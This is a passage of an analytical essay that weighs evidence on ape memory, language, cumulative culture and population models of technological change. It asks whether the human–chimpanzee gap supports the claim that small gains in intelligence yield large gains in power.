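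Despite these results, people still cite Ayumu as proof that chimpanzees have better memories than we do. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, the economist Jason Collins corrected his own earlier post making this claim and noted how widely the claim had spread. De Waal defends it better, saying that Ayumu can remember all nine numerals with 80% accuracy, that no human had managed this as of 2016, and that Ayumu beat a British memory champion. The two practice studies used five numerals, so they don't settle what people could do with nine after equal training. But they do show that the original comparison measured differences in practice at least as much as differences between species. They also weaken Matsuzawa's suggestion, reported in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, that our ancestors traded this sort of memory for language, because the students had language and could still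 learn the task.

Ayumu may not have been using working memory in the usual sense. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his skill to eidetic imagery, a detailed mental snapshot that some children seem to have. Chimpanzees show a much lower capacity on other tasks. Read and colleagues estimate that they can hold about two items at once, compared with about seven for human adults. One piece of evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where wild chimpanzees crack nuts using one loose stone as an anvil and another as a hammer. A quarter of them never learn to combine the three objects, although they see others do it every day. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, where fixed tree roots serve as anvils and there is one less object to keep in mind, all of them learn.

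This estimate probably exaggerates the difference. Other things besides memory could explain why a chimpanzee fails to crack nuts. The human figure of seven also depends partly on strategies such as repeating words silently, and without them the usual estimate is about four. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to avoid those they had already emptied. The best performers remembered at least four choices, and one remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues reasonably object that the experimenters compared their best chimpanzees with average children. A typical chimpanzee very likely holds fewer items in memory than a typical person, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the ratio.

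### What apes learned from language lessons

Chimpanzees can't produce most speech sounds, so from the 1960s researchers taught them to use signs, plastic tokens or keyboard symbols. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned signs from American Sign Language, and a gorilla called Koko learned more than 400 signs. Researchers wanted to know whether apes could combine signs into sentences, where the order and grouping of words affect the meaning.

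*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes a chimpanzee called Nim, who was raised among people who signed to him and to each other. He learned 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations. At first these looked grammatical, because he tended to put certain signs in certain positions. But over 19 months the average length of his utterances hardly grew, whereas children's utterances get steadily longer and more complex. His longer strings added little information, as when "play me" became "play me Nim". The longest had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Videotapes showed that his teachers had prompted most of his utterances by signing just before he did. Films of other signing apes showed a similar pattern.

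In a later essay, *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace went further and argued that chimpanzees do not even learn words, because they use signs to get rewards and not to name things. That seems too strong. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (Schoenemann, 2022) describes a chimpanzee called Sarah who was asked the colour of an apple. Her token for "apple" was blue, but she answered with the token for "red", so she was evidently thinking of the fruit and not of the token.

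Apes understand more language than they can produce, and the best evidence is Kanzi, a bonobo who heard spoken English from an early age. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. The primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave Kanzi 660 spoken commands, many of them so odd that he was unlikely to have heard them before. Forty of the commands came in pairs that differed mainly in word order, such as pouring the Coke in the lemonade or the lemonade in the Coke. The researchers scored 31 of these 40 as correct. The psychologist Clive Wynne calls this scoring too generous, since Kanzi sometimes needed several prompts. The researchers counted it as correct when Kanzi, asked to put water on a carrot, threw the carrot out into the rain.

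Schoenemann rescored the test, treating most partly correct answers as wrong, and still found that Kanzi carried out both commands correctly in 14 of the 20 pairs, far more than chance would give. An ape who knew the words but guessed at the order should have reversed about half the commands, but the original scorers recorded only two outright reversals. Kanzi therefore seems to have learned that word order matters. But *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes a reanalysis by the linguist Robert Truswell, who found that Kanzi's accuracy dropped steeply on requests such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato", which require the listener to treat "the oil and the tomato" as a single unit. Apes can learn some symbols and at least one rule of order, but no ape has come close to the open-ended sentences of an ordinary four-year-old.

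### Adult reasoning

Most direct tests compare apes with small children, and the results agree fairly well. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence*, great apes under normal circumstances reach at most about the level of a child of three and a half. An experiment that Read and colleagues describe shows the gap widening after that age. A peanut lies in a tube too narrow for a hand and can be reached only by adding water until it floats up. When the tube already held some water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees solved the problem by spitting in more. Among children, who had a pitcher, 17% of four-year-olds, 50% of six-year-olds and 75% of eight-year-olds succeeded. When the tube started dry, none of 23 chimpanzees and no four-year-olds solved it, but 42% of eight-year-olds did.

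There is no comparable scale for adults. Tasks that chimpanzees can attempt without instructions are usually so easy for human adults that they all get full marks, so the tasks can't show the size of the gap. Harder tasks mostly need words, numbers or diagrams, which people learn from others. A fair test of the brain alone would require adults who had grown up without any culture, which nobody could ethically arrange. Herrmann and colleagues think such people would develop few distinctively human skills.

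Symbols can improve an ape's reasoning too. In one task, a chimpanzee points to one of two piles of sweets and receives the other, so it should point to the smaller pile. Chimpanzees failed with real sweets, but those that had learned number symbols succeeded when symbols replaced the piles. An adult human has thousands of such aids, so it is very hard to tell how much of the gap between adult humans and chimpanzees comes from the brain and how much from what other people have taught the human. If most of it comes from the brain, human and chimpanzee minds differ greatly, and the histories of the two species are poor evidence that a small improvement in a mind brings a huge gain in power. If most of it comes from teaching, the difference between the brains could be small, but its effects would depend on having a culture to learn from.

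## Why do people build on one another's knowledge when chimpanzees barely do?

Chimpanzees have traditions. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites a survey of 39 chimpanzee habits, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting, that are common in some populations and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason. Yet none of these habits has become as elaborate as a bow and arrow. Researchers disagree about whether people accumulate knowledge because they are better at learning from each other or because they are better at thinking. The answer affects which human advantage the chimpanzee comparison is about.

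### Better copiers or better thinkers

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Herrmann and colleagues tested on toddlers and apes, humans have special skills for learning from other people. Those skills would let useful knowledge survive long enough for later generations to improve it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) attributes people's ability to build on one another's knowledge mainly to general reasoning. He argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", living by working out how things behave and making tools and plans to exploit them. Smarter individuals invented more and could master harder skills, so culture grew. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, quote his view that our ancestors happened to have a set of traits that made intelligence more useful to them than to other species. Pinker compares the result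 to the elephant's trunk, an extreme trait produced by ordinary evolution.

Both accounts have to explain why only one species took this path. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suggest that special abilities for copying use up resources, and aren't worth having until there is something useful to copy that an animal couldn't learn more easily on its own. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a computer model that produces a similar barrier. When the simulated animals already learned mostly from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, provided that copying was more than 85% accurate. When they began by learning mostly on their own, copying had to be nearly perfect. The modellers acknowledge that they chose assumptions unfavourable to social learning, so the exact percentages mean little. People who put reasoning first can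 point to a similar barrier for large brains, which use a lot of energy and are worth having only in animals that live long enough to benefit.

Stout and Hecht think that cumulative culture emerged gradually, with several abilities developing together. They point to knapping, the craft of striking flakes from a stone to make a tool. In one set of experiments, people who practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months understood the craft much better by the end but had hardly improved at controlling their blows. A teacher can explain where to strike, but learners have to find out for themselves how each stone responds, so they alternate between watching and practising. Learning such a skill takes both copying and problem-solving. Toolmaking also became harder while our ancestors' brains tripled in size. This fits the view that copying and problem-solving evolved together, though we can't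 tell from stone tools which led at any given time.

People can also improve things they don't understand. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* cites an experiment in which people made a wheel turn faster over several generations, each learning from the one before, without gaining any understanding of the physics. But the participants were modern adults who knew they wanted a faster wheel, so we can't infer from the experiment how a species with much weaker reasoning would have done.

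### How reliable copying has to be

Transmission fidelity is the chance that one individual copies a skill correctly from another, and small improvements in it can make a skill last much longer. Suppose that each person who has a skill passes it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability p. Counting the inventor, an average of 1/(1 − p) people will have the skill before someone gets it wrong. Raising p from 90% to 95% halves the error rate and doubles that average from 10 people to 20.

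Complex skills need more reliable copying because they have more steps to get right. If a skill has ten steps and learners copy each one correctly 95% of the time, they copy the whole skill correctly only about 60% of the time, so it lasts for an average of 2.5 people.

| Chance of copying each step correctly | Average number of people who have a one-step skill | Average number who have a ten-step skill |
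|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100 |

In a real group, several learners may watch the same expert. If each expert has two learners and each learner succeeds 45% of the time, an expert leaves 0.9 successors on average and the skill eventually dies out. At 55%, the average is 1.1 and the skill can spread. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in a quantity causes a large change in outcome as the quantity passes a critical value.

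Lewis and Laland used a simulation to test whether skills that last longer also become more complex. Each simulated group began with two of ten basic skills. At every step, the group either invented another of the ten, combined two skills it had, modified one or lost one. Groups were less likely to lose more useful skills. Each simulation ran for 5,000 steps, and the researchers varied the probability of each kind of event, setting the probability of loss between 20% and 70%. When the probability of loss was above 50%, culture stayed simple and sometimes vanished. At 40%, the groups built up large collections of complex skills. The probability of loss accounted for 75% of the variation in an overall score for how rich a group's culture was. Considered separately, combination accounted for 30%, modification for about 10%, and invention from scratch for almost nothing.

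The threshold at 50% follows almost directly from the rules. Every step either adds a skill or removes one, so a group that loses skills more than half the time can't build up a collection. At 40%, it gains a net of about one skill every five steps, or roughly a thousand over the whole run. Invention was also bound to matter little, since there were only ten skills to invent, all of them simple. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that their model rules out a lone genius creating something complex from nothing. They also ran a version in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most.

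The simulation uses the rate of loss as a stand-in for copying accuracy and includes no actual copying, on the grounds that skills last longer when individuals copy them more accurately. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured how accurately skills are typically passed on in any species. Their work shows that a modest improvement in copying could have had a huge effect, but not that this happened to our ancestors.

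*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of people made and passed on objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. It reports that improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could use teaching or language. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, describe a study that compared two-year-old children with the other great apes on eight tasks, each with two solutions. Participants watched a member of their own species use one of the solutions. On the first attempt, only the children showed any sign of copying it. The other apes showed some copying on half of the tasks, but only when the researchers pooled all their attempts. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that when conditions vary, learners may preserve a skill better by combining copying with trial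 and error than by imitating exactly. Conditions vary in this way for knappers, because every stone is different.

Chimpanzees are also reluctant to change their habits. Henrich and Tennie describe chimpanzees who had learned one way of exchanging tokens for food and kept to it even when most of their group used another. They switched when the other method brought five times as much food. A group like that would ignore many of the small improvements that make up most technology. Humans have a milder version of this problem. *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies* reports that children were more likely to stick with a problem-solving strategy someone had shown them than with one they had found themselves.

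### The three-stage puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of three- and four-year-old children in Scotland, chimpanzees in Texas and capuchin monkeys in France (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, 2012). Sliding a door uncovered a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

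| | Participants | Time with the box | Reached at least stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 19 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 in four groups | 30 hours per group | 5 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 18 to 22 in one group | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

Four more groups of chimpanzees each included a female whom the researchers had trained to solve all three stages, and they did little better.

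The children treated the box as a shared project. They told each other what to do 23 times, copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had received neither instruction nor gifts and had not mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues tested several other explanations for the animals' failure and found little support for them. Dominant chimpanzees did not monopolise the box, and the chimpanzees weren't content with carrot, since many poked stalks through the air holes to try to get the best food.

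The researchers concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were responsible for the children's success. But they had shown only that successful children got more help, not that children needed it. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, including Dean and Kendal, later tested this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020). They gave the same box to 35 children, one at a time for 20 minutes each, and found that children could reach the last stage alone. The difference between the species remains large, but it could partly reflect how easily a single child can work out buttons and dials.

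Reindl and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two definitions of cumulative culture. Some researchers count any tradition that gradually improves as individuals copy and modify it. Others also require a result that no individual could have invented alone. The puzzle box results meet only the looser definition. Results from a different box come closer to the stricter one, because groups of children reached levels that children working alone did not. But *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* cautions that the groups and the children working alone did not have the same amount of time.

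Chimpanzees may also be capable of more than the experiment showed. Victoria Horner, a primatologist who commented on it in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, said that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other but need longer to invent new behaviour and to learn it from others. She thought the results showed that humans are much better at cumulative culture, not that chimpanzees have none. Most of what chimpanzees have to learn is also much more ordinary than how to open a puzzle box. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, a recent study of wild chimpanzees, points out that an adult often knows several hundred foods and how to eat them, and that researchers have rarely studied how young chimpanzees learn this.

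### Can animals learn what they can't invent?

Some researchers, including Tennie, doubt that apes copy know-how at all. They propose that each ape reinvents a skill for itself, perhaps after noticing where others feed or which objects they use. If so, a chimpanzee tradition could never go beyond what a single chimpanzee might invent, which they call the "zone of latent solutions". They cite captive apes that worked out techniques used by wild apes, such as nut-cracking, without having seen them.

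van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put in the ball and push the drawer shut. The boxes stood in the chimpanzees' enclosures for three months with plenty of balls nearby, and nobody solved them. The researchers then trained one female from each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. Learning was slow and uneven. One chimpanzee learned after watching nine successes, while another watched 406 and never did.

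The second phase added an expert, but the box was also in a different place and a person supplied the peanuts. Still, the order in which chimpanzees learned depended on how often they had seen someone succeed, which is hard to explain if they were all working it out alone. The researchers could only narrow the share of learning that came from others to between 18.5% and 100%. They also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied actions or learned which objects mattered and where to use them. So the experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they are unlikely to invent, but much weaker evidence of how accurately they copy.

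Bumblebees can also learn from one another a behavior that none of them worked out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bees had to open a box by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one to reach sugar water. Three untrained colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, longer than most bumblebees spend foraging in their lives, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train bees to do the first step only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab. But when 15 untrained bees foraged alongside trained partners, five learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

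The bees may not have needed to imitate anything. All five successful learners had partners who squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and a bee that followed close behind would have made the same movement. Five other bees had partners who pushed the tabs separately, and none of these five learned. Bridges and colleagues also note that wild bumblebees have no confirmed culture. In temperate regions their colonies rarely outlive one generation, and the young queens who start new colonies have little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

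These experiments make it unlikely that cumulative culture is rare simply because animals can't learn what they couldn't invent. But in both cases humans designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. The other animals learned one finished skill and did not improve it. A puzzle that a bee can't solve in 24 days is also not comparable to a technology that took people centuries to develop.

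### Do wild chimpanzees build on each other's tools?

A few wild chimpanzee populations use several tools in sequence. In parts of the Congo basin, they punch a hole into an underground termite nest with a stout stick, then fish out the termites with a thin stem whose end they have frayed. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, used genetic evidence of past migration to investigate where such tool sets came from. According to the University of Zurich, where one site had a complex set and another had a simpler version, usually with some of the same parts, the genetic evidence indicated that females had once moved between the populations. The researchers infer that chimpanzees built the complex sets by adding to or modifying the simple ones. Andrea Migliano, an anthropologist on the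 team, calls this cumulative culture at an early stage.

This is probably the best evidence that wild chimpanzees build on what others have done, but it is indirect. Nobody saw the simple version develop into the complex one, and populations that exchanged migrants may also have shared habitats or genes that made the same tools useful. We also don't know whether a single clever chimpanzee could invent a complete set. Even if the researchers are right, these sets are among the most elaborate technology chimpanzees have produced.

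### Culture that keeps going

Homing pigeons show how a culture can accumulate improvements until none are left to make, since a route home can't improve once it is straight. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of pigeons repeatedly flew home while researchers swapped in new birds. These changing pairs found efficient routes faster than single birds or fixed pairs, apparently because newcomers introduced variations and the pairs kept the useful ones.

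Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture is special because it doesn't run into such limits. They think other species also accumulate cultural changes and pass them on faithfully. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives two of their examples. Humpback whale songs become more complex as they spread between groups, and each new queen leafcutter ant takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony. This has gone on for so long that the ants' fungus now differs genetically from wild fungus.

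Morgan suggests that animals stop building on one another's knowledge because they can't easily imagine subgoals or long sequences of actions. When he makes breakfast for his sons, he has to get out the pots, cook the ingredients and serve the food, and each of these involves smaller steps that must be done in the right order. People can keep extending and nesting such plans, so there is nearly always something more they could make or do.

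This explanation is closer to Pinker's than it may appear, because nesting one goal inside another is an ability of individual minds. It also fits the evidence that chimpanzees can keep only a few things in mind at once, and that Kanzi had trouble treating "the oil and the tomato" as a unit. The fungus is the weakest part of the case. Its genes do much of the copying, so we can learn little from it about how accurately ants, or any other animals, pass on knowledge.

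It is also hard to show that a culture is open-ended, since nobody can watch it forever. Lewis and Laland date hand axes to 1.8 million years ago, and the more complex technique that followed, preparing a stone before striking off the tool, to only about 200,000 years ago. An observer midway between those dates might well have concluded that human culture had reached its limit too. Either the ability to keep making progress evolved late, or continued progress requires more than that ability.

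### Degree or kind

The abilities behind cumulative culture seem to differ mostly in degree between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can learn from each other, including things they are unlikely to invent alone, and may sometimes combine older techniques into new ones. Yet only humans have traditions that clearly exceed what any individual could invent and that keep growing, which looks like a difference in kind. A threshold effect could explain both. If chimpanzees copy slightly too poorly for complex skills to survive and humans copy just well enough, a fairly small difference in copying ability would produce a huge difference in culture.

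That is plausible, but nobody has measured transmission fidelity well enough to say how close chimpanzees are to a threshold. There may also be more than one obstacle. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model by Denton and colleagues in which several barriers prevent accumulation, so removing one might achieve little. Language is the difference most likely to be one of kind rather than degree, since no other animal has anything close to it, and all 23 cases of teaching at the puzzle box involved speech. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise social life instead, arguing that our ancestors evolved accurate copying and teaching as they began to cooperate with non-relatives and move freely between camps. Van Leeuwen says in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics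 what they cannot innovate* that humans are much more inclined to learn from others, and readily adopt behaviour that seems to serve no purpose, but he suspects that the main causes of the gap lie elsewhere.

If chimpanzees mainly lack accurate copying, the comparison with them supports the leverage claim, but the small change that mattered was in how well individuals pass on what they know. The comparison would then be weak evidence that making a single mind somewhat cleverer brings a similar gain in power. If chimpanzees mainly lack nested planning, the change was in individual reasoning, and the comparison supports the claim as Yudkowsky and Soares intend it.

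## How did people with much the same brains go from foraging to industry?

The first known farmers sowed crops in the Near East about 11,500 years ago, after more than 95% of the history of *Homo sapiens* had passed. The later steps toward industry came much closer together.

| Step | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million |
| Toolmaking that probably built on earlier generations' work | 600,000 |
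| Early *Homo sapiens* in Africa | 300,000 |
| Main spread out of Africa | 50,000 to 60,000 |
| Farming | 11,500 |
| Writing | 5,200 |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 |

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, arrived at the date of 600,000 years ago by counting the steps in making stone tools of different ages. They estimated how complex a tool can get without cumulative culture from the tools of other primates, the work of inexperienced human knappers and random flaking. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps until 1.8 million years ago, which was within the range of those comparisons. It took 4 to 7 steps from then until 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 afterwards. Wood and fibre rarely survive, so accumulation could have begun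 earlier in other crafts. But if the date is roughly right, the first *Homo sapiens* were born into a culture that was already accumulating, and their descendants still took nearly 290,000 years to start farming.

A late change in the brain probably doesn't explain the delay. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* notes that populations in different parts of the world developed farming and cities independently within the past 10,000 years. The ancestors of Native Americans had separated from other Eurasians well before anyone farmed, yet their descendants domesticated maize, built cities and, in Mexico, invented writing. The common ancestors of both groups probably already had the necessary abilities, since otherwise the same abilities would have had to evolve separately in Eurasia and the Americas.

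The end of the ice age probably helped people start farming, because ice-age climates were dry and unstable and would have made crops unreliable. But this can't be the full explanation, because an earlier warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, lasted longer than the present one has so far, and there is no sign that anyone farmed in it. Something besides the climate had changed by the present warm period, and one candidate is the number of people who could learn from each other.

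### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that a large, well-connected population works as a collective brain, which can invent and remember far more than any of its members. His *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) sets out the reasoning in a simple model.

Suppose that N people try to learn a skill, such as making nets, and all of them copy whoever is best at it. Copying is difficult, so the typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount α. But learners' results vary, and β measures how widely. Through luck or a successful experiment, a few learners may end up better than the expert, and the next generation copies the best of them. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average skill then changes in each generation by

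−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. More varied results also help, because they include more lucky successes.

The skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). This critical population is about 615 learners if α is 7 times β, and about 1,670 if α is 8 times β. The table shows how two such skills change, in units of β, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800.

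| | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α/β = 7) | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder skill (α/β = 8) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

In the smaller population, people keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one, even though nobody has become less intelligent. Someone may reinvent the harder skill, but there are too few learners for anyone to match the inventor, so the skill is lost again.

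The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it implies that a skill above the threshold improves forever. In reality, a craft gets harder to copy as it gets more refined, so α rises until progress stops. A larger population gets further before that happens, but the logarithm means the population has to be 2.7 times as large each time α/β rises by one.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. After leaving out children and the old and allowing for men and women doing different work, he gets about 800 potential learners for any one craft.

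The Tasmanians of that time had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets. The Tasmanians also seem to have lost some skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones vanish from the record around the same time, and European visitors wrote that eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. Stone tools, meanwhile, got slightly better, as the model predicts for easier skills.

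Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in a cold, maritime climate. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived somewhere colder and had similar food, but they had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger populations to the north.

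Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that Tasmanian technology declined. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters, which is harder. Vaesen and colleagues describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich calls the same boats crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along by swimming beside them.

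The critics have the stronger argument here. If bone points were easy to make, the model doesn't explain why Tasmanians lost them but kept baskets. Mainlanders did have more tools, but they may have invented many of the extra ones after rising seas cut Tasmania off. That would support Henrich's claim that large populations invent more, but not his claim that small ones lose skills. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, where they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

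### Do larger groups keep more skills?

Vaesen and colleagues also attack the assumption that learners copy the best person available. In small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if that were the only way to learn, population size would make no difference. Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually start with their parents and later copy someone more successful. They point out that the 2004 paper covered the case where people copy the best person only some of the time. Skills then change more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

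That answer is a little too generous, because the equation for this case leaves out any loss when children learn from their parents. If children lose as much skill copying their parents as they would copying an expert, only those who copy the expert advance the skill. There is still a critical population size, but it roughly doubles when half of the learners copy the expert, from about 615 to 1,230 in the easier case.

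Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported a link between population and complex tools, and six did not. In one of the two, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans and found that islands with fewer people had simpler tools. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool a group had, and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools.

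Most of the six negative studies pointed to environmental risk instead. *Tool use as adaptation* describes one, on North American hunter-gatherers, which found some evidence that people make more specialised tools where their food supply is more likely to fail. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies should have counted everyone who shared information, not just the members of each group. A band of 200 that regularly meets its neighbours may share information with thousands of people. The objection is fair, and it makes islands a better test, because the sea makes contact easier to judge. But the theory is hard to refute if nobody can measure how connected populations are. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read 2012) rejects the link even for Oceania. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who get better through practice, and neither of the two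 positive studies allowed for that.

Experimenters can set the group size. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) showed players of a computer game how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then let them play in groups of 2 to 16 and learn from each other between rounds. Larger groups were better at preserving the net. *Complexity and technological evolution* accepts this as evidence that larger groups help people maintain a complex technology, but adds that it doesn't show technology becoming more complex. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes another experiment in which chains of people learned tasks such as tying complicated knots. They did much better when each newcomer could watch five people instead of one.

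But more teachers don't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes improved over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's work, possibly because those who saw more had too many designs to keep in mind. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups produced the most complex virtual objects when they were large and only partly connected. If everyone sees everything, people are likely to settle on the same design early and stop exploring others. Larger populations and more contact probably do help people keep and improve difficult skills, but the evidence is too weak to support thresholds as exact as Henrich's.

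People also don't need to understand what they are improving. In the wheel experiment, French students in 14 chains of five took turns moving weights along the spokes. The wheel's average speed down a track rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, out of a possible 154, while the students' scores on a test of why some wheels are faster stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and those who received a partial theory mostly tried designs that fitted it and learned less about what it left out.

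### People, ideas and food

Henrich's model explains how a population keeps its skills, but the populations in it don't grow. The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) added population growth by combining two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's argument that population rises until people have barely enough to live on, so better technology eventually means more people rather than richer ones. The second is that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast.

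Together these ideas describe a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people. If P is the population, its percentage growth rate is kP, where k is a constant. That rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Such a population barely grows for a very long time and then seems to explode, even though its people are no cleverer than their ancestors.

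Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years, and found that growth did speed up as population rose, until the 1960s. Like Henrich, he also used the rise in sea level when the ice melted, which cut several populations off from each other. By 1500, Africa, Europe and Asia together had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out. Kremer's model predicts this ranking, because the largest region started with the most people to have ideas. But there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

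The simplest version of the model predicts that population growth took far longer than it did. In the mid-1960s there were about 3.3 billion people, growing by about 2% a year. If the growth rate had always been proportional to population, 4 million foragers would have been growing by only 0.0024% a year, and their descendants would have needed about 41,000 years to reach 3.3 billion, but they took about 11,000. A looser version, in which doubling the population raises the growth rate by 70% instead of 100%, gives about the right figure. This is plausible because different people often have the same idea, but the 70% was chosen to fit that one figure, so the match is not much of a test of the model.

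The loop also doesn't explain why industry began in Britain, which had fewer than 10 million people in 1760, when China had around 200 million. Historians disagree about how much was due to cheap coal, high wages, or close contact between scientists and craftsmen. Britain's own population was never the relevant number, because British inventors could draw on ideas from all over the Old World, including paper and gunpowder from China. How people use the gains from better technology also matters. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed even as technology has improved, because richer families have had fewer children.

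Kremer's loop and Henrich's model may explain why the steps in the timeline came ever faster. Farming increased the population and let some people specialise. Writing let knowledge survive the death of everyone who had it, and printing let a learner in one city copy an expert in another. In Henrich's terms, farming and printing raised N, and writing lowered α.

### Have brains changed since farming began?

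Ten thousand years is about 350 generations, which is long enough for natural selection to change people. Many adults can digest milk, for instance, because of mutations that spread after their ancestors began to keep animals. If selection also improved people's minds, some of the growth in human power since farming began could have come from better brains.

The best evidence comes from Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and looked for variants that became steadily more or less common. They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects that many variants have on a trait in people today. Migration can make such scores misleading. For example, the score for height seemed to change enormously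 over time, but the trend disappeared once they allowed for how the people were related.

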